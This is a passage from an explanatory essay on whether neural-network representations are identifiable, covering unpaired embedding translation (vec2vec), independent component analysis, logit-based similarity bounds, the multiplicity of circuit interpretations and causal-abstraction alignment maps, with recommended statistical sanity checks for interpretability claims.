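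Lässig is interested in content that depends only on what is inside a system, which allows a better defence. On that view, the network for digits and the network for speckled cards have the same content because they have the same internal structure, so the thought experiment doesn't refute the view. But the shared content can't be "a handwritten 3" or "a pixel near the centre", since these descriptions fit only one of the networks. It would have to be more abstract, such as "the fourth of ten classes that resemble one another in this way". Lässig's scores are for naming actual digits and distances, so they don't measure content of that kind.

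### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Lässig's method needs five labelled networks, but researchers can sometimes match two models without any labelled examples. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Vectors from different models are generally incompatible. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*) trained a translator called vec2vec on vectors from two models. Each model's vectors represented a million short texts, and no text appeared in both sets.

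The translator has to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's real ones. Translating a vector and then translating it back should return the original, and the translated vectors should have the same dot products with one another as the originals. For one pair of models, dropping either of the last two requirements reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%. Training was unstable, so the team kept the best of several attempts.

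The researchers tested the translator by translating one model's vector for a new text and checking whether, out of 8,192 candidates, the result was closest to the other model's vector for the same text. For models built on different base networks, it was closest for 82–100% of texts. The highest cosine similarity between a translation and the correct vector, 0.92, is less impressive because it comes from two models that share a base network. For such models, the untranslated vector was already closest to the correct one at least 99% of the time.

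Translation worked less well on texts that differed more from the training texts. On medical records, accuracy for models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%.

The translator isn't told which vectors correspond, so it has to match the two collections by their shape. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, work out when this is possible. Suppose two models describe the same data and we use a measure of distance that both share. If the data have no symmetry, only the correct map between the models fits exactly. When points are spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation fits equally well. If they crowd around one place, rotations about that place still fit, but a few unequal clusters can rule out every rotation and reflection. Syrota and colleagues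 prove that an arbitrarily small change to the data can break all the symmetries.

The success of vec2vec is therefore good evidence that collections of text embeddings are lopsided, and that those from different models are lopsided in similar ways. This is a stronger result than fitting a rotation to paired activations, where the researcher specifies which activations correspond.

Jha and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for a geometry that all models share. They present it as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a common representation of the world as they improve. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement in overall geometry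 disappeared. Models of different kinds, such as image and text models, still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. This doesn't undermine the translations between text models, but it may help explain the poor results with CLIP.

The success of vec2vec doesn't show that the shape of the vectors determines what they mean, either. The translator only turns one model's vectors into another's. Jha and colleagues can interpret the result because they can run any text through the second model and see which vector it produces. They also know in advance that both collections come from texts in the same language. This helped them recover some information from up to 80% of a set of company emails for which they had only the vectors. Without access to either model, they could still line up the two collections, but they wouldn't know what any vector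 was about.

Even with access to a model, we could not always determine what a text is about. A collection of real letters and a novel with exactly the same text would produce identical vectors, although only the real letters are about people who exist.

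## Theorems that recover hidden factors up to a rotation or a relabelling

Researchers can match two collections of embeddings by their shape only if the shape has no symmetry. Statisticians face the same obstacle when they try to infer hidden causes from data. They assume that unobserved variables, called factors, produced the data, and ask whether unlimited data of the same kind would determine the factors. If it would, the factors are identifiable. Often statisticians can prove only that the data determine the factors "up to" some change, such as a rotation or a reordering, that would leave the data looking the same.

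The two freedoms are especially hard to distinguish here because an identifiability theorem relates a network's coordinates to factors in the world. "Up to a rotation" could therefore mean either that we can choose the axes freely or that we don't know which variables the network represents.

### Height and weight, or their sum and difference

Suppose two machines in a clinic each give a reading that mixes a person's height H and weight W:

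x₁ = 2H + W

x₂ = H + W.

We measure H and W in standard deviations from the average and treat them as independent, although tall people tend to be heavier. A statistician who doesn't know the two formulas collects readings from thousands of people and tries to recover H and W.

Now define a rescaled sum and difference:

S = (H + W)/√2

D = (H − W)/√2.

The readings are also mixtures of S and D, since x₁ = (3S + D)/√2 and x₂ = √2·S. If H and W follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), the probability of each combination depends only on H² + W², which equals S² + D². So S and D are also independent and follow the same bell curves. Both pairs give exactly the same distribution of readings, as does any other rotation of H and W, so the statistician cannot tell from any number of readings which pair is height and weight.

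Suppose instead that everyone is exactly one standard deviation above or below average in height, and likewise in weight, and that all four combinations are equally common. S and D are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. If S is √2, the person is tall and heavy, so D must be 0. If S is 0, D is either √2 or −√2. The only independent pairs are H and W themselves and versions of them with a different order, sign or scale.

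Comon proved the general result in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994). As *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* summarises it, the data determine the mixing formulas except for the order and scale of the factors, provided that the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible, whereas the older principal component analysis only makes them uncorrelated. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle explain in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that the stronger requirement removes the older method's freedom to rotate.

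Kurtosis, used earlier to detect outliers in the residual stream, can also be used to find the right axes. In the example with four kinds of people, H has a kurtosis of 1 and S has a kurtosis of 2. Any weighted sum of Gaussian factors has a kurtosis of 3. So the statistician can transform the readings so that they are uncorrelated and have equal spread, then rotate the axes until the kurtosis is as far from 3 as possible.

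Even then, the statistician doesn't know which recovered factor is height, or whether a positive value means tall or short. The four kinds of people lie at the corners of a square, and eight ways of assigning them to the corners fit the readings, just as eight fitted the drawing of the four acquaintances. Measuring and weighing a tall, light person reduces the eight to two, and doing the same for a tall, heavy person leaves one.

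### Testing what a rotation changes

To find out what "up to a rotation" means in a particular case, we can keep the trained network fixed, pick one of its states, and check whether two descriptions that differ by a rotation disagree about when that state would be correct.

Suppose a network's state is (1, 0) for a person of average weight who is one standard deviation taller than average. One researcher describes the state as H = 1 and W = 0. Another uses rotated axes and describes it as S = 0.71 and D = 0.71. Both count the state as correct for exactly the same people, so they differ only in their choice of axes.

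A third researcher keeps the same numbers but interprets them as S = 1 and D = 0. The state would then be correct for someone who is 0.71 standard deviations above average in both height and weight. This researcher disagrees with the other two about what the network represents. If the factors are Gaussian and we know only the distribution of the readings, we can't rule out this interpretation, so there is target indeterminacy. Observing which people produce which states would give strong evidence against it, because the state (1, 0) occurs when the person is tall and of average weight.

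The theorem for Gaussian factors doesn't distinguish between using a rotation to choose new axes and using it to reinterpret the old ones, because either use leaves the distribution unchanged.

### Disentangling the factors behind images

Researchers who study disentanglement want each coordinate of a network's state to follow a single factor behind the data, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture. Pictures don't depend on these factors linearly, so Comon's theorem doesn't apply. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that disentanglement from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data.

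Suppose height and weight vary continuously and independently across people. We can convert each person's height to its percentile, then to the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian (a bell curve). Doing the same for weight gives two independent Gaussian variables. If we rotate these by 45 degrees and convert back through the percentiles, the two new variables are independent and have the same distributions as height and weight, but each depends on both height and weight. A model that can learn any nonlinear mixing can therefore explain the data equally well with either pair.

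In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish statistical from structural identifiability, which earlier work often treated as one property. Representations are statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same ones, up to a simple change such as a rotation. They are structurally identifiable if they also match the true factors behind the data.

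Their main theorem applies to hidden layers in many kinds of network, if training fixes the network's outputs. If the layers after a hidden layer preserved all distances, fixing the outputs would also fix the distances between hidden states, and we could only rotate, reflect or shift the whole set. Real layers distort distances. If they stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the hidden states from two training runs can differ, after the best rotation, by up to an amount proportional to √(2L + L²). ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotational freedom, leaving only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined.

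In practice the agreement is looser. For two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the average error, as a fraction of the diameter of the set of states, was 0.219 after the best reordering, 0.150 after the best rotation and 0.131 after the best linear map. ICA, which doesn't need to know which states correspond, gave 25% of the rotation's improvement, compared with 59% for a pair of image models. Nelson and colleagues call the linear match between language models excellent, but an error of 0.131 leaves a good deal unexplained.

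Structural identifiability needs stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the model must reconstruct the data perfectly, and the data must change roughly in proportion to the factors. On four collections of images with known factors, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) raised the average score for keeping factors in separate coordinates from 0.39 to 0.65. The best specialised method scored 0.59. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the known factors to choose among training settings.

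They also applied ICA to a model of cell images, then trained decision trees to detect whether a gene had been altered. For the gene MTOR, the trees scored 0.705 with ICA's axes and 0.679 with random ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Decision trees look at one coordinate at a time, so their scores depend on the choice of axes. The improvement shows only that ICA's axes are convenient for the trees, and isn't evidence that the cell model's states represent anything new.

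Even perfect structural identifiability would not rule out target indeterminacy, because the definition takes the true factors as given. In the greenhouse where the warmer place is always brighter, a network that exactly recovers the temperature difference also exactly recovers the brightness difference, so it meets the definition for both.

### What next-token probabilities determine

For language models, theorists ask how far the output probabilities determine the final state from which the model computes them. Write f(x) for the final state after the text x, and g(y) for the vector the model uses to score token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). As with any two layers that have no nonlinearity between them, we can multiply the states by any invertible matrix and the token vectors by its inverse transpose without changing the scores.

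Under mild conditions, this is the only freedom. To prove it, pick a reference token y₀. Then

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two models give the same probabilities for every text, these dot products must agree. Suppose the states have m dimensions. Choose m tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, and put them in the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the other model and f′ its final state. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

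f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

One matrix therefore converts every final state of one model into the corresponding state of the other. The result holds even if the two models have different architectures, so they may compute these states in different ways.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) stresses that next-token prediction determines the final states at best up to an invertible linear map, which need not be a rotation. Two models with identical outputs could therefore get different RSA or CKA scores when we compare their final states with colours.

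Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so it matters whether nearly equal outputs guarantee similar internal states. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that they do not, when closeness is measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measure gives little weight to answers that both models consider very unlikely. If both are almost certain that a picture shows a cat, the KL divergence can be tiny even if one gives "truck" a chance of one in a million and the other one in a billion. But that gap can reflect a large difference in how the models' states are arranged.

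One experiment used pairs of models whose clusters of states for different labels were in different orders. Lengthening the label vectors made both models more confident and reduced the KL divergence between them from 0.89 to 0.0001. But their average CCA score, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed at about 0.001.

Something similar happened with two trained image classifiers that had almost equal test errors. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other it lay between those for cars and horses. Their CCA score was 0.55. This case is less striking than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1 and their states had only two dimensions, which left little room to arrange ten labels.

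The truck states still stand for trucks after the rearrangement, since trucks produce them in both networks. But if content depends on relative position, as Churchland held, the two networks have somewhat different concepts of a truck.

A different measure of closeness does guarantee similar states. It compares the models' raw scores, or logits, which change a lot when a probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that if two models' logits are close enough, a linear map approximately turns one model's final states into the other's.

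They then tested this by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that recognised birds and attributes such as crest colour. Students that minimised KL divergence learned to classify the birds, but a linear probe could read the attributes from their states only slightly better than the 3% expected by chance. For students that minimised the absolute differences between their logits and the teacher's, the probe's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than on the teacher.

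### Many circuits for one behaviour

Both freedoms are separate from the question of which mechanism a network implements, meaning the series of steps by which it gets from input to output. An engineer can know every step in the thermometer network without knowing whether it represents temperature or brightness. We can also agree that a calculator's display shows the sum of two numbers without knowing how the calculator adds.

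Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria identify a single mechanism. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

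They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates, and found 535.8 per circuit on average. A single neuron can have several interpretations. For example, suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 when both are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations of 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true".

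The two readings differ in which gate they treat as a step in the network's computation, but not in when a state is correct. An activation of 1 occurs when exactly one input is on, and then OR is true and AND is false. Méloux and colleagues kept the weights fixed and did not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new interpretation, so neither parameter symmetries nor simple relabelling can explain the large number of interpretations.

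They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the effect levelled off at four gates.

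XOR has only four input patterns, which leaves few chances to tell one mechanism from another. There is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to such simple tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. We can't infer from this how many there would be in a language model, where nobody could check them all.

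### Aligning any network with any algorithm

The search for the 159 matches used a method from causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Suppose an algorithm receives two pairs of items, checks whether the items in each pair match, and outputs "yes" if the two answers agree. If a network implements this algorithm, part of its hidden state should encode whether the left pair matches.

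To test this, we run the network on an input where both pairs match, then replace that part of its state with the corresponding part from an input where the left pair doesn't match. This swap is an uncompensated change that should flip the output from "yes" to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

The network may not store the answer about the left pair in particular neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back to the original ones. The map is usually a rotation, which they train to make the swaps succeed.

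Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, we can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
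- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Every input leaves a distinct state, so the state determines the input. The map can therefore use the state to look up the algorithm's answer after the swap, and return a state that makes the network give that answer. We then learn no more about how the network computes from the alignment than we learn about the world from Newman's made-up relations.

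In their experiments, the maps were trained neural networks. For a small network that solved the task with two pairs, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in all three. Someone using only rotations might conclude that the third layer no longer carries the separate answers. With the most complex maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights, which could not do the task.

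They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with models that had random weights. Since these models violate the last assumption, the problem extends beyond the cases that the theorem covers. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable map. For another algorithm, which copies the first item before computing the answer, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map.

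### Restricting the maps and testing explanations

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that, in the largest Pythia model they tested, rotations came close to perfect alignment only after full training, roughly when the model could do the task. A separate reason to prefer linear maps is that the next layer multiplies a state by a matrix, so it can use a linear direction immediately, whereas a map with many layers may do computations that the network never does.

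Linearity is still an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a clearly nonlinear way. At that time, no pretrained language model was known to represent a variable of an algorithm nonlinearly. This is some support for linear maps, but researchers who mostly look for linear representations would probably miss nonlinear ones.

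One can also require an alignment to work in new cases. The nonlinear maps did well on new sentences containing familiar names, but failed on names that had not appeared in training. A lookup table would fail in the same way, so testing on unseen names is useful. Passing that test would not prove that only one algorithm fits, because two algorithms could both generalise.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning it, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to emotion. Similarly, a probe could use the states of a language model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probe can learn to do this because such a model still gives different texts different states.

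The paper therefore recommends repeating an analysis on networks with random weights and reporting whether the trained network does better. Twenty such networks are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. It also suggests randomly rotating the residual stream as a comparison. This is a good check on claims about particular coordinates, but it can't test an alignment method that searches over all rotations, because the method could undo the random one.

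If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They think the best one depends on whether we want to control the network, predict its behaviour or detect deception. This view is reasonable for explanations with different purposes, but it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who kept the purpose and criteria the same and still found thousands of explanations.

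*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that preferring the simplest explanation may not help either, because a symmetry of the model can exchange two equally simple explanations. Suppose a network has two identical neurons and gives the right output whenever at least one of them is active. A circuit containing only the first neuron works as well as a circuit containing only the second, and no rule could choose between the circuits without relying on how the neurons are numbered. Deleting either neuron changes nothing, but deleting both makes the network fail. The accurate explanation is that either neuron is enough, which neither circuit shows by itself.
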